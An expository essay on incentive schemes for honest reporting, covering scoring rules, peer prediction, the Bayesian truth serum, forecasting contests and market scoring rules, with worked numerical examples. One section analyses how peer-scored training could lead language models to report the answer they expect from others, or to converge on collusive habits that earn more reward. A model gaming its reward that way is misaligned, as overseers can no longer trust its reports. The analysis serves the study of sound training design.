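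If the company multiplies the odds when there was only one test, it counts the same evidence twice. It will give a probability of 0.94 to sites of which only 80% have oil, and its forecast will lose about 0.02 per site on the quadratic score. Treating two separate tests as one loses the same amount. But the error from double counting grows with the number of reports. If ten geologists read a single test and each honestly reports 0.8, multiplying their odds gives odds of more than a million to one in favour of oil, when the evidence supports only 4 to 1.

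The company also needs to know what probability each geologist started from. Suppose only one site in ten has oil, so Ann and Ben began at 0.1, and conditionally independent evidence raised each of them to 0.8. Each piece of evidence must have multiplied the odds by 36 to move them from 1 to 9 up to 4 to 1. Both pieces together bring the odds to 144 to 1, or a probability of 0.993. So two honest reports of 0.8 can justify a combined probability of 0.8, 0.94 or 0.993. Formulas for combining reports often rely on a *common prior*, the assumption that everybody started from the same probabilities.

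In the coin example, no formula for combining the two probabilities would help. Ann and Ben each honestly report a probability of 0.5 that the coins match, although between them they have enough information to know the answer. The questioner would have to ask what they saw.

A long record can settle some of this. If Ann and Ben never disagree, they are probably reading the same test, since separate tests would give opposite results about a third of the time. The company can also look back at sites where both said 0.8 and count how many had oil.

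### Copying, ignorance and hearsay

Suppose Ben has run no test, but he sees Ann's report, trusts it and repeats it. He now believes 0.8, so his report is honest and he expects the same score as Ann, 0.84, but the company has paid twice for one test. A proper score discourages copying only when it would misstate Ben's belief. If he thinks Ann is incompetent and still believes 0.5, repeating her 0.8 lowers his expected score from 0.75 to 0.66. If he has a positive result from a separate test, he believes 0.94 after seeing her report, and repeating her 0.8 lowers his expected score by about 0.02.

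A forecaster with no evidence should report 0.5, which earns 0.75 under the quadratic score whether or not there is oil. If the company doesn't want to pay for that, it can subtract 0.75 from every score without changing which report is best. The forecaster with no evidence then gets nothing. Ann expects 0.09, though she will owe the company 0.39 if the well is dry.

Even with this deduction, the payments do not match what each report is worth to the company. With Ann's test alone, the company's own forecast has an expected score of 0.84. If Ben runs a separate test, that score rises to about 0.88. If he instead gives a second reading of Ann's test, it stays at 0.84. Ben's expected payment is the same in both cases.

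Suppose Ben has a positive result and hears Ann's report before giving his own. If he thinks they ran separate tests, his belief rises to 16/17 and he should report about 0.94. If he thinks they read the same test, he should stay at 0.8. Ben needs to consider how their signals are related here to work out what he believes, but the scoring rule then works as before. If he mistakes one test for two, his report of 0.94 will be honest but too high, and he will lose about 0.02 on average.

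Hearsay also makes the company's job harder. If Ben already used Ann's result to reach 0.94, multiplying the odds from both reports counts her test twice and gives 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.985. The company should use Ben's report alone. Ann has no reason to mislead Ben when each of them is scored separately, but a prize for the better forecast could give her one.

### Several events at once

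The organizer of a weekend festival asks a forecaster for the probabilities of rain on Saturday and on Sunday, and pays her the sum of two quadratic scores, one for each day. She believes the probability is 0.7 for each day. Wet days tend to come together, so the two events are correlated, but she still maximizes her expected payment by reporting 0.7 for both.

The forecaster shouldn't adjust her reports to account for a connection between Saturday and Sunday. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however the parts are related. Her best report is therefore 0.7 for each day, and the two reports together have an expected score of 1.58.

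But the organizer can't tell from her answers how likely it is to rain on both days. That probability is 0.7 if a wet Saturday is always followed by a wet Sunday, 0.49 if the days are independent, and could be as low as 0.4. If the festival can survive one wet day but not two, this is the number he needs most. He can ask her for it as a third question and add a third score. Or he can ask for the probabilities of all four combinations of wet and dry days and score them as a single forecast.

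The correlation does affect how much the total varies. If the two days always match, the forecaster gets either 1.82 or 1.02 for her first two answers. A forecaster who dislikes risk may want to hedge against that variation.

### When other people's reports are the only check

Economists have designed payments for honesty in settings where nobody will ever observe whether a report was true, and where assumptions about private information are essential. Suppose two neighbours have to decide whether to build a shared road. Each will either gain $3,000 from it or lose $2,000, and only she knows which. A central agency asks both for their values and builds the road if the reported values add up to more than zero, which they do unless both neighbours report a loss.

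The agency can make honesty best by paying each neighbour any gain the other reports from the decision, and charging her any loss the other reports. Each then wants the decision that is best for both of them. But the agency has to fund these payments. If both gain from the road, it pays each of them 3. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979) looked for a scheme in which the payments always cancel out.

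In their solution, the agency pays each person the *average* benefit of her report to the others, using her probabilities for what they will report, and collects the money from them. Suppose each neighbour gives the other an even chance of gaining. If she reports a gain, the road is certain to go ahead and the other neighbour gains 3 or loses 2, so she receives the average, 0.5. If she reports a loss, the road goes ahead only when the other gains, so she receives half of 3, or 1.5. She also pays for her neighbour's reward, but that amount does not depend on her own report, so it does not affect her choice.

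A neighbour who would gain from the road expects 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 if she is honest. If she claims a loss, she still has an even chance of getting the road, and expects 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. A neighbour who would lose from the road expects 0.5 if she is honest and −1.5 if she lies. So whether she gains or loses, each neighbour does best by being honest, as long as she expects the other to be honest.

Now suppose their values are correlated, perhaps because both depend on how much traffic the road will bring. A neighbour who gains thinks the other has a 90% chance of gaining too. If she claims a loss, the road will probably be built anyway, and she expects 0.9 × 3 + 1.5 = 4.2. Telling the truth still gives her an expected 3.5, so she lies. The agency could try to correct for this by calculating each reward from the beliefs that someone with the reported value would hold. If a neighbour who loses thinks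 the other has only a 10% chance of gaining, the rewards become 2.5 for reporting a gain and 0.3 for reporting a loss. Then the neighbour who loses has the incentive to lie, because she expects 0.5 from claiming a gain and only 0.1 from telling the truth.

To rule out such cases, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet impose an independence condition, which requires that a person's probabilities for other people's private characteristics not depend on her own. They call this "very restrictive", since it means that everyone's beliefs are common knowledge. They prove that a weaker "compatibility" condition, which some correlated beliefs satisfy, is enough for a balanced scheme to exist when each person has finitely many possible characteristics. Roughly, this condition excludes cases in which every person could change the pattern of reports in the same way by misreporting, so that the agency could not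 tell whom to fine. They leave open whether the weaker condition is necessary.

An auctioneer can profit from correlation in what bidders know. Cremer and McLean (1985), in *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist*, gave conditions under which a seller can take the buyers' whole surplus, meaning everything they would have gained from the trade. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, then worked out exactly when a seller of a single object can earn as much, on average, as if he knew what each bidder was willing to pay. This depends on whether he can construct suitable lotteries.

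In an invented example, two bidders each value a painting at either $100 or $60. Each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other's value matches her own. The seller asks both for their values, sells to the higher bidder at the value she stated, and tosses a coin if they tie. A $100 bidder gains nothing by being honest. If she claims $60, she wins only if the other bidder also says $60 and she wins the toss. This has a probability of 0.1 and gains her $40, so lying earns her $4 on average.

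The seller therefore adds a side bet for anyone who says $60. That bidder receives $3 if the other bidder also says $60 and pays $12 if the other says $100. A genuine $60 bidder thinks a match has an 80% chance, so she expects to break even. A $100 bidder who says $60 thinks a match has a 20% chance, so she expects to lose $9 on the bet, more than the $4 she would otherwise gain by lying. Both types do best to be honest if the other bidder is, and on average the seller keeps the whole surplus. The bet is a quadratic score of the $60 bidder's forecast of what the other will say, scaled up by 25 and with a constant subtracted so that an honest forecaster expects zero.

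The trick would fail if the two bidders' values were independent, because both types would have the same beliefs about the other bidder. A bet that breaks even on average for an honest $60 bidder would then also break even for a pretender. With more than two possible values, the seller can find a bet that breaks even on average for an honest bidder of one type and loses money on average for all pretenders only if the honest bidder's beliefs about the others are not a weighted average of the beliefs that go with the other values.

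The seller's method has other weak points. A $60 bidder may lose the auction and still owe $12. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites an earlier finding that full extraction fails when bidders are risk-averse or have limited liability (a cap on their losses). The seller must also know the 80% figure to set the stakes. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) notes that the standard results assume a common prior and a fixed, finite number of types.

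The oil company doesn't need to know how its forecasters' knowledge is related, because it can check their forecasts by drilling. The seller of a painting can't observe what it is worth to a bidder, so he has to check her report against someone else's, which works only if he knows how the two are related. Kong and colleagues point out that peer prediction, which scores people's reports against one another, also exploits correlation. Lehmann advises against such methods whenever the questioner can check the truth, because they turn forecasting into a game in which each person's reward depends on what the others say.

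## Eliciting beliefs when no outcome is ever observed

The third premise was that the questioner eventually observes the event, but for many questions the questioner never does. Only a hotel guest knows whether she enjoyed her stay, and a minister who rejects a plan never learns what it would have done. Lehmann adds forecasts of events that nobody now alive will see, and of disasters that would make any payment worthless. An expert who collects her fee only if her firm survives does best to report a zero chance of bankruptcy, whatever she believes.

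The questioner can still ask several people and compare their answers. The simplest method is to pay them when their answers match. In 2004 von Ahn and Dabbish built a computer game in which two players see the same picture and score if they type the same label. It was a cheap way to collect labels for training AI systems. But the players are guessing what other people will say. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx but does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species.

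### Scoring a prediction of someone else's answer

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; journal version 2005) introduced the *peer-prediction method*, a way to pay for honest answers even when they are unusual. The example below applies the paper's numbers to hotels.

A travel company wants to know whether a hotel is well run. Half of all hotels are well run. At a well-run hotel 85% of guests have a good stay, and at a badly run one 45% do. Clara and Dan have both stayed at this hotel, and their experiences are independent given how well run it is.

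The company asks Clara only whether her stay was good or bad. It then works out what a guest with that experience should expect Dan to say. Out of 200 guests, half at each kind of hotel, 70 have a bad stay, 15 of them at well-run hotels and 55 at badly run ones. After a bad stay, the chance that Dan's was good is therefore

(15 × 0.85 + 55 × 0.45) / 70 = 0.54.

After a good stay, the same calculation gives 0.71. The company treats the relevant number as Clara's forecast that Dan will say "good", waits for Dan's answer, and pays her the quadratic score:

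| Clara's answer | Dan says "good" | Dan says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" (forecast 0.71) | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| "Bad" (forecast 0.54) | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Suppose Clara's stay was bad. She still thinks Dan's was probably good, so a payment for agreeing with him would lead her to say "good". Under peer prediction, she expects 0.75 from saying "bad" and 0.72 from saying "good". If her stay was good, she expects 0.79 from saying "good" and 0.76 from saying "bad". Each answer is in effect a bet on Dan's report, and the honest answer is the bet that suits her belief about him. Clara doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as she trusts the company to do the calculation correctly and expects Dan to be honest.

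If guests report one after another and the company scores each against the next, the last guest has nobody to be scored against and no reason to be honest. The guest before her then has no reason either, and so on back to the first. To prevent this, Miller and colleagues suggest holding back the last three reports and scoring those guests against one another in a ring.

### What the company has to know

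An ordinary proper score works even if the questioner knows nothing about the forecasters, because each forecast is scored against the outcome. Here the company has to supply the forecasts of 0.54 and 0.71 itself, so it needs to know the common prior, including how many hotels are well run and how often each kind disappoints its guests.

If Clara doesn't share that prior, an honest answer may no longer give her the best expected score. Suppose she had read excellent things about the hotel and started with a probability of 0.9 that it was well run. After a bad stay, she still gives Dan a 0.73 chance of a good one. Under the quadratic score, her expected score is higher for the answer whose forecast is closer to her belief. The forecast for "good" is 0.71, so she reports a good stay even though hers was bad.

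The two guests' experiences must also be related. Miller and colleagues require *stochastic relevance*, meaning that different experiences lead Clara to different predictions of Dan's answer. Suppose the company instead asks each guest to toss a fair coin in private and report the result. Clara gives Dan a 0.5 chance of heads however her own coin lands. Any bet on Dan's report is therefore worth the same to her after heads as after tails, so the company can't give her a reason to report each result truthfully. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, credit Zhang and Chen with the general proof that no method can make honesty strictly best without stochastic relevance.

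Conditional independence is less essential. If Clara and Dan had both slept above the same noisy bar, their experiences would be more closely correlated than the hotel's quality alone explains. The company could still use peer prediction, but it would need to know about the bar to calculate the right forecasts.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, also from 2004, doesn't require the questioner to know the prior. Each guest answers two questions: was your stay good or bad, and what share of guests will say "good"? She earns points for an accurate prediction. She also earns points if her own answer turns out to be "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the guests collectively predicted. This second part of her score is the logarithm of the actual share of guests who gave her answer, divided by an average of the predicted shares. (The average is a geometric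 mean, which averages the logarithms.)

Clara expects her own answer to be surprisingly common. After a bad stay, she expects 46% of guests to say "bad". But she knows that guests who had good stays will predict only 29%, so the average prediction should fall between 29% and 46%. She therefore expects guests, on average, to underestimate how many stays were bad. By the same reasoning, a guest who had a good stay expects them to underestimate how many were good.

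With many guests and the same hotel figures, Clara expects the second part of her score to be about 0.15 if she truthfully reports a bad stay and −0.19 if she claims a good one. She therefore does best to be honest, even though she thinks a small majority will say "good".

The guests must still share a prior, although the company needn't know it. Zheng and colleagues add that the guests' signals must be symmetric and conditionally independent given some hidden state, such as the hotel's quality. *Collective Revelation*, which discusses the truth serum alongside related methods, illustrates the assumption with a question about wine. It is as if each person tossed a coin to decide whether they prefer red or white, and everyone knew the distribution behind the tosses. People must also be unsure how popular red wine is, because otherwise they could learn nothing about anyone else's taste from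 their own.

Prelec's original method also needs a very large group. Kong and colleagues note that honesty is guaranteed to be an equilibrium only with infinitely many participants. Later versions work with two or three participants but often allow only yes-or-no answers.

### Everyone can give the same empty answer

Clara's reason to be honest depended on Dan being honest. Suppose she expects him to say "good" however his stay went. The table then gives her 0.92 for saying "good" and 0.78 for saying "bad", so she should say "good" too. If Dan expects the same of her, neither can gain by changing their answer alone. Economists call this a *Nash equilibrium*, and honesty by both guests is another.

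Two guests also earn more if they both always say "good" than if they are both honest. They get 0.92 each instead of an average of 0.78, and the company learns nothing. Always saying "bad" is an equilibrium too, but it pays only 0.71 each. Clara loses about 0.03 by lying if Dan is honest, but they each gain about 0.14 if they both always say "good". Increasing all the payments increases both the loss and the gain in proportion.

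Kong and colleagues found that peer prediction has between seven and nine equilibria when there are two possible answers, the signals are positively related and the score is strictly proper. In most of these equilibria, people choose at least some of their answers at random.

Their remedy starts with a proper score chosen so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports carry some information. They then fine each participant whenever all the other participants give the same answer as one another. Her own report can't change whether she is fined, so the fine doesn't affect which report is best for her, but it lowers what people earn in equilibria where reports carry no information. The group must be large enough that honest people will rarely all agree by chance, and no version of the remedy works with only two participants. In one of their examples, where the share of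 people with a positive signal could be anywhere between 50% and 90%, 30 participants are enough.

The truth serum has the same weakness. Lehmann notes that it has dishonest equilibria in which participants score at least as high as in the honest one, and concludes that no method of this kind can fully prevent collusion.

### Using many questions

A questioner with many similar questions can make empty answers worthless more directly. Suppose Clara and Dan have each rated many hotels, including some of the same ones. The company pays Clara based on how often her rating matches Dan's for the same hotel, minus how often her rating of one hotel matches his rating of a different one. Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced this kind of scheme in 2013.

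If both guests are honest, they agree about the same hotel 62.5% of the time. Their answers about different hotels match 54.5% of the time, because good stays are more common than bad ones, so the payment averages 0.08. If both always say "good", they agree 100% of the time in both comparisons and get nothing. The company doesn't need to know the prior, because it can estimate chance agreement from the answers about different hotels.

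This scheme depends on a new kind of independence, between tasks. Zheng and colleagues describe the standard assumption that tasks are independent and identically distributed. In the example, knowing one hotel's quality and its guests' experiences must not help predict another's, and all the hotels must come from the same mix of good and bad ones. The experiences of guests at the same hotel must still be related.

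Either half of the assumption can fail. Suppose one owner runs all the hotels equally well or equally badly. After a bad stay, Clara then revises her estimate of Dan's answers for the other hotels as much as her estimate of his answer for this one, so the two comparisons cancel and she expects to earn nothing by answering honestly. Or suppose the shared hotel is a luxury resort and the others are hostels where Dan says "good" only 20% of the time. After a bad stay at the resort, Clara may still think there is an 80% chance that Dan enjoyed his. She then expects to score 0.6 by saying "good" and −0.6 by saying "bad".

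Most analyses also assume that each person follows the same strategy on every task. The questioner can encourage this by shuffling the tasks so that participants can't tell which tasks count for which comparison. Zheng and colleagues name two methods that also require conditionally independent signals, and another that requires the questioner to know something about how the signals are correlated. The simple agreement scheme for yes-or-no answers needs neither, as long as one participant's answer makes the same answer from the other more likely than usual.

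Even with many tasks, the company can't detect whether Clara and Dan are both consistently reversing their reports. If they both say "good" after bad stays and "bad" after good ones, they agree as often as before and still earn 0.08. The company would need outside knowledge, perhaps from inspecting a few hotels itself, to tell whether the reports are reversed.

### What happened when people tried it

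"Trick or treat", by Gao and colleagues, reported the first experiment on peer prediction in 2014. Online workers played a game over many rounds. In each round they received one of two private signals and reported one of two answers, and the researchers showed them all four possible payments. Lehmann reports that the players soon coordinated on false answers that paid more. A control group that received a fixed payment each round told the truth more often.

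The test favoured the fixed payment in some ways. Honesty took no effort, because players only had to report the signal they had seen. Playing repeatedly also gave them time to learn to coordinate. Kong and colleagues add that the researchers told the players what they would earn but not that honesty was an equilibrium, which a real questioner would want to point out. Still, the experiment confirmed that people can find the better-paying dishonest equilibria.

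Most studies of the truth serum tell participants that honest answers will earn the most but don't explain the formula, so they test the effect of that claim rather than the formula itself. Lehmann calls this the *intimidation method*. It works about as well whether or not the researchers calculate the scores. The claim may also be false, since honest answers earn the most only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions hold.

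John, Loewenstein and Prelec used this approach in their 2012 survey of psychologists. For each of ten questionable research practices, respondents said whether they had engaged in it, what percentage of their peers had, and how many of those peers would admit it. One group read that the truth serum rewards honest answers and received a link to Prelec's paper. The other group got no such incentive. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers paid the rewards to charities. The group offered the incentive admitted to slightly more of the practices.

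Lehmann doubts that the payments rewarded honesty. The truth serum makes honesty the best strategy only if the other respondents are honest, but the third question presupposes that some psychologists will lie. The scoring also assumes that psychologists' estimates of how common a practice is differ only because their own conduct differs, when a psychologist may also have read about scandals or watched her colleagues.

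Other studies compared what people said they would do with what people did. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people giving away real money donated 44% of their earnings. A second group, answering hypothetically, said they would donate 77%, and a third, who had been told that honesty would pay, said 47%. Barrage and Lee had students vote on donating to public causes. 40% voted in favour when the donations were real, 81% when they were hypothetical, and 66% when they were hypothetical and the students had been told about the truth serum. The announcement reduced the exaggeration in both studies, but by much less in the second.

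Frank and colleagues asked people to toss coins and roll dice, and paid them more for reporting heads and high numbers. Announcing the truth serum reduced false reports, while showing people their scores added little. The serum requires people's signals to be related, but tosses of a fair coin are independent, so its scoring could not reward honest reports. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from the announcement.

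Some evidence suggests that the payments can matter too. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants said which names they recognized from a list that included invented ones. The researchers made no claim about honesty and only showed participants their scores after each answer. Participants claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey went on. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tested a simpler method, *peer betting*, and explained the payments in full. Participants had to work out which of two boxes was correct, and could do an extra unpaid task to get more evidence. Those who bet on their peers' answers did more of these tasks than those on a flat fee, though fewer than those who bet on the true answer.

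These methods mostly ask for a verdict, such as yes or no. To elicit a probability, a questioner can score each forecast against the average of the others, but this rewards forecasters for reporting the average they expect, even if it differs from their own belief. Someone who believes 0.2 and expects the others to average 0.1 should say 0.1.

Karger and colleagues tested a version of this in 2021 with 1,284 online participants and ten forecasting tasks. One group received no reward for accuracy, one received a proper score, and one was paid for predicting the forecasts of a team of proven experts. The group that predicted the experts' forecasts was significantly more accurate than the unrewarded group and about as accurate as the group that received a proper score. But participants may well have expected the experts to be close to the truth, and they would have less reason to expect that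 of their peers.

Lehmann reviews more than 25 such methods and does not yet recommend any of them for practical use. He argues that they should be compared with simply asking people, which often works well. Few studies have shown that a method's incentives improve on simply asking.

### Language models as one another's peers

Suppose a questioner asks several language models whether pieces of software contain a security flaw, cannot check the answers, and rewards each model in training according to the others' answers. Some of the assumptions are easier to meet here than with hotel guests. The questioner can ask each model thousands of questions in shuffled order and run the models separately. Models that learned from much the same text may also come closer to sharing a prior, and their answers will certainly be related.

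But models trained on the same data may share mistakes, so their signals are unlikely to be conditionally independent. Suppose two models each judge 80% of programs correctly, and half the programs have a flaw. If the models' errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time, and their score under the agreement scheme is 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. If they make the same errors, they always agree, and their score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The models are equally accurate in both cases, but they score nearly three times as high when they make the same errors, even though their answers then give the questioner less information.

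The models in the second pair are honest, since each reports the verdict it reached, but comparing them cannot reveal an error they share. If the questioner knew how often they err together, the original peer-prediction method could still make an honest report the best one to give, but it would reward an honest mistake as readily as an honest correct answer.

A better model that recognizes the other models' mistakes gets 0.3 if it gives its own verdict, which agrees with theirs on 80% of the programs, and 0.5 if it gives the verdict it expects from them. The reward therefore pushes the most knowledgeable model towards dishonesty. Like the player who recognized the Iberian lynx, this model knows both the right answer and the popular wrong one, whereas the theory assumes that each participant has one signal of the same kind as everyone else's.

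Training also repeats the game many times, as Gao and colleagues' experiment did, so models could learn a shared habit that earns more reward than honesty. Lehmann cites work by Feng and colleagues in 2022 showing that one multi-task method still has an honest equilibrium when the participants learn from their rewards, but that doesn't guarantee that a particular group of models will reach it. A questioner could look for shared errors by testing the models on programs whose flaws are known, though the models may share different errors on harder programs.

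If an expert could find the true answer at great expense, the questioner may not need peers. Lehmann points out that a proper score keeps its properties when the questioner applies it only with some fixed probability. The questioner could ask each model for a probability, have the expert check one program in a hundred, and multiply those scores by a hundred. A model's expected score is then the same as if the expert had checked every program, provided the expert is right and the model's answer doesn't affect which programs the expert checks.

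## Contests, markets and cooperating forecasters

The fifth premise was that a forecaster's payment doesn't depend on anyone else's report. Contests and markets violate this premise by design. Forecasters who share their winnings cause a different problem, because they care about the total even if the company scores each of them separately.

### One prize for the best forecast

Suppose the oil company gives a single bonus to whichever of its two geologists gets the higher quadratic score at a site. Ann believes the probability of oil is 0.8 and expects Ben to say 0.9. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses these two beliefs to show that such a contest can reward exaggeration. If Ann says 0.8, she beats Ben only when the site is dry, which she gives a 0.2 chance. If she says 0.95, she beats him whenever there is oil, which she gives a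 0.8 chance. Exaggerating lowers her expected score by only 0.02 but quadruples her chance of the bonus.

Ben can reason the same way, so each wants to report a slightly higher probability than the other. If a coin toss settles ties, both can end up saying 1. Each then wins half the time, and a geologist who said less would win only if the site were dry. The company learns only that both geologists think oil is more likely than not.

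A contest can also reward a forecaster for guessing differently from the others. Suppose three forecasters know that an amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest guess wins. If all three say 0.5, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one of them says 0.49 instead, that forecaster wins whenever the amount is below 0.495, which is almost half the time.

People do play contests this way. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 contest to forecast American college basketball games on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. He told Kaggle that he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Organizers have reason to accept the distortion because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is easier to pay.

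Exaggeration can help the questioner. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. A simple average is often too cautious when forecasters have separate evidence. But a questioner who combines the reports better will usually want honest ones.

### A lottery that rewards honesty

Changing the scoring formula can't make honesty strictly best in a contest that always gives the prize to the top score. If Ben's report is fixed, each report Ann could make either wins or loses if there is oil, and either wins or loses if there is none. That allows only four patterns for infinitely many reports, so many reports must give her exactly the same chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues use this argument to prove that no contest without an element of chance can make honesty strictly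 best.

Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters, each wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others),

where the score is any strictly proper one that stays between 0 and 1. These probabilities are never negative and always add up to 1. Ann's report doesn't affect the other scores, so her chance of winning is highest when her own expected score is highest. If she says 0.8 and Ben says 0.9, she has a 0.485 chance of the bonus if there is oil and a 0.585 chance if there is none. Weighted by her belief, that is 0.505. Saying 0.95 would lower it to 0.494.

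Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would bring back a reason to lie. The sum is smaller when the less likely outcome happens, so a point is worth more then. Ann would have a 0.525 chance of winning if she honestly said 0.8 and a 0.529 chance if she said 0.7.

The lottery only slightly favours the better forecaster. If 80% of sites like this one have oil, Ann is right and Ben is overconfident, but she still wins only 50.5% of the time. With 100 forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can be above 2%. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one event, under mild conditions, no other honest contest that always favours the more accurate forecaster does so more strongly.

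With many events, the organizer can run a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1, though sometimes slowly. If Ann says 0.8 and Ben says 0.9 at every site, Ann needs about 27,000 sites to have a 95% chance of winning. If the organizer added up their quadratic scores instead, she would need about 170 sites, provided both forecasters stayed honest.

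This version also requires what Witkowski and colleagues call *belief independence*, which means that news about one event must not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, or about what her rivals said about them. Suppose three wells tap the same reservoir, so either all of them have oil or none does. Ann believes the probability of oil is 0.5, and Ben reports 0.9 for each well. If Ann is honest, she wins each lottery with probability 0.38 if there is oil and 0.78 if there is none. The first lottery decides the bonus only if she and Ben split the other two, which happens with probability 0.47 if there is oil and 0.34 if there is none. Winning the first lottery is therefore worth more to her when there is oil, so she does better to report 0.58 for that well than 0.5.

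The organizer can avoid this problem by choosing one event at random and running only its lottery. Reporting honestly is then the best strategy no matter how the events are related, but the better forecaster's advantage stays small.

### Markets that pay for improvements

The economist Robin Hanson's *market scoring rule* turns a proper score into a market. The market displays one probability, and anyone may change it. A trader who changes it receives the score of her new probability and pays the score of the one she replaced.

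Suppose the company opens a market at 0.5 and uses the quadratic score. Ann has a positive test and moves the probability to 0.8. She gains 0.21 if there is oil and loses 0.39 if there is none, so she expects to gain 0.09. Ben then moves it to 0.94 because of his own positive test, and expects to gain about 0.02. Each trader in effect pays the one before, so the company pays only the last score minus the opening one, which is at most 0.25 however many people trade.

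Unlike separate scores, the market pays Ben nothing for repeating Ann's report, because he would leave the probability at 0.8.

The company's subsidy also gives people a reason to trade. In a market where one trader's gain is another's loss, rational traders who share a prior won't trade, because an offer to bet suggests that the person making it knows something. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) recall this classic result in *Gaming Prediction Markets*.

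A trader who acts only once should report honestly. The previous report fixes the score she pays, so she can only maximize the score she receives. But a trader who can come back may want to influence what others do in the meantime.

### When it pays to wait or bluff

Suppose Ann trades, then Ben, then Ann again. Ben has only one trade, so he reports his belief honestly. If Ann can work out his evidence from his report, her second trade moves the probability to the value their combined evidence supports. Her first trade then doesn't affect the final probability or the total the two of them earn, so she wants Ben to earn as little as possible.

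If Ann and Ben have run separate tests of the same site, each 80% accurate, Ann should report at once. She then expects to gain 0.09, and Ben about 0.04. If she waits and Ben reports first, their expected gains are swapped.

Suppose instead that Ann's test shows whether a site has a source rock, which produces oil, and Ben's shows whether it has a cap rock, which traps it. A site has oil only if it has both. Each is present at half of all sites, independently of the other, and the market opens at 0.25. If Ann reports honestly at once, her expected profit is 0.0625 and Ben's is 0.125. If she waits until Ben has reported, these amounts are reversed, so waiting doubles her expected profit.

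She can do even better by bluffing if Ben trusts her. Suppose she has found no source rock, so she knows the site is dry. She moves the probability up to 0.5, as if she had found one, and loses 0.1875 on the trade. Half the time Ben has found a cap rock, so he moves the probability to 1, and Ann gains 1 point by moving it to 0. On average she makes 0.3125, while Ben loses 0.25. Ben would eventually stop trusting her, and the company would then learn little from her first report.

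The two cases illustrate the main result of Chen and colleagues, who study markets that use the logarithmic score. Immediate honesty is the only equilibrium when traders' signals are conditionally independent, but it is not an equilibrium when the signals are unconditionally independent, as with the two rocks. With unconditionally independent signals and no limit on how long trading can go on, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades.

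Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional independence is usually a good model when the truth is already settled and produces the signals. In their example, a batch of goods is made from good or bad materials, and customers observe whether their own purchases break. They suggest that unconditional independence can fit cases where the signals help determine the outcome, as when each voter knows only her own vote.

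As a remedy, they propose reducing the rewards for later trades. In the rock example, Ann earns less by waiting or bluffing than by being honest if her second trade counts less than half as much as her first. They also report that, in studies of prediction markets without a market maker, some attempts to manipulate prices succeeded and others failed.

### Substitutes and complements

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives a more general account. Two pieces of information are *substitutes* if having one makes the other less valuable, and *complements* if having one makes the other more valuable. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because each helps only a little in predicting rain on its own, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

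Traders rush to report in every equilibrium if their signals are substitutes in a strong sense, and delay as long as they can if the signals are complements in a similarly strong sense. The strong sense is necessary because a trader can also reveal part of what she knows or give a random hint, so the value of the other information must fall (for substitutes) or rise (for complements) after partial reports too.

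Whether signals are substitutes depends on the score as well as the evidence. Chen and Waggoner prove that conditionally independent signals are always substitutes under the logarithmic score, but they give a case where they are not under the quadratic score. Suppose 90% of sites have oil and the geologists run separate tests that are 80% accurate. Under the quadratic score, the first test is worth 0.015 and the second 0.019, so each geologist would rather report second. Under the logarithmic score, the first test is worth 0.073 and the second 0.059. One negative test lowers the probability of oil only to 0.69, but two lower it to 0.36, and the quadratic score puts a larger share of the total value on that second step than the logarithmic score does.

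The company can therefore encourage early reports by its choice of score in some cases, but not all. Chen and Waggoner show that when each trader sees one of two fair coins and the market is about whether the coins match, the coins are complements under every proper score.

### A sure gain from working together

Suppose the company goes back to paying each geologist a separate quadratic score. Ann believes the probability of oil is 0.4 and Ben believes it is 0.8. They agree to share their earnings and both report 0.6.

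| Reports | Total if there is oil | Total if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.64 + 0.96 = 1.60 | 0.84 + 0.36 = 1.20 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |

Together they earn 0.08 more whether or not there is oil. If there is oil, Ann pays Ben 0.16, and if there is none, Ben pays Ann 0.24. Each then has 0.04 more than they would have earned by reporting honestly, without taking any risk or changing their mind.

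Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, call this *arbitrage*, the usual word for a riskless profit. Under the quadratic score, the gain is the sum of the squared differences between each forecaster's belief and the average belief. It is zero if they agree, and nine times as large for beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 as for beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6.

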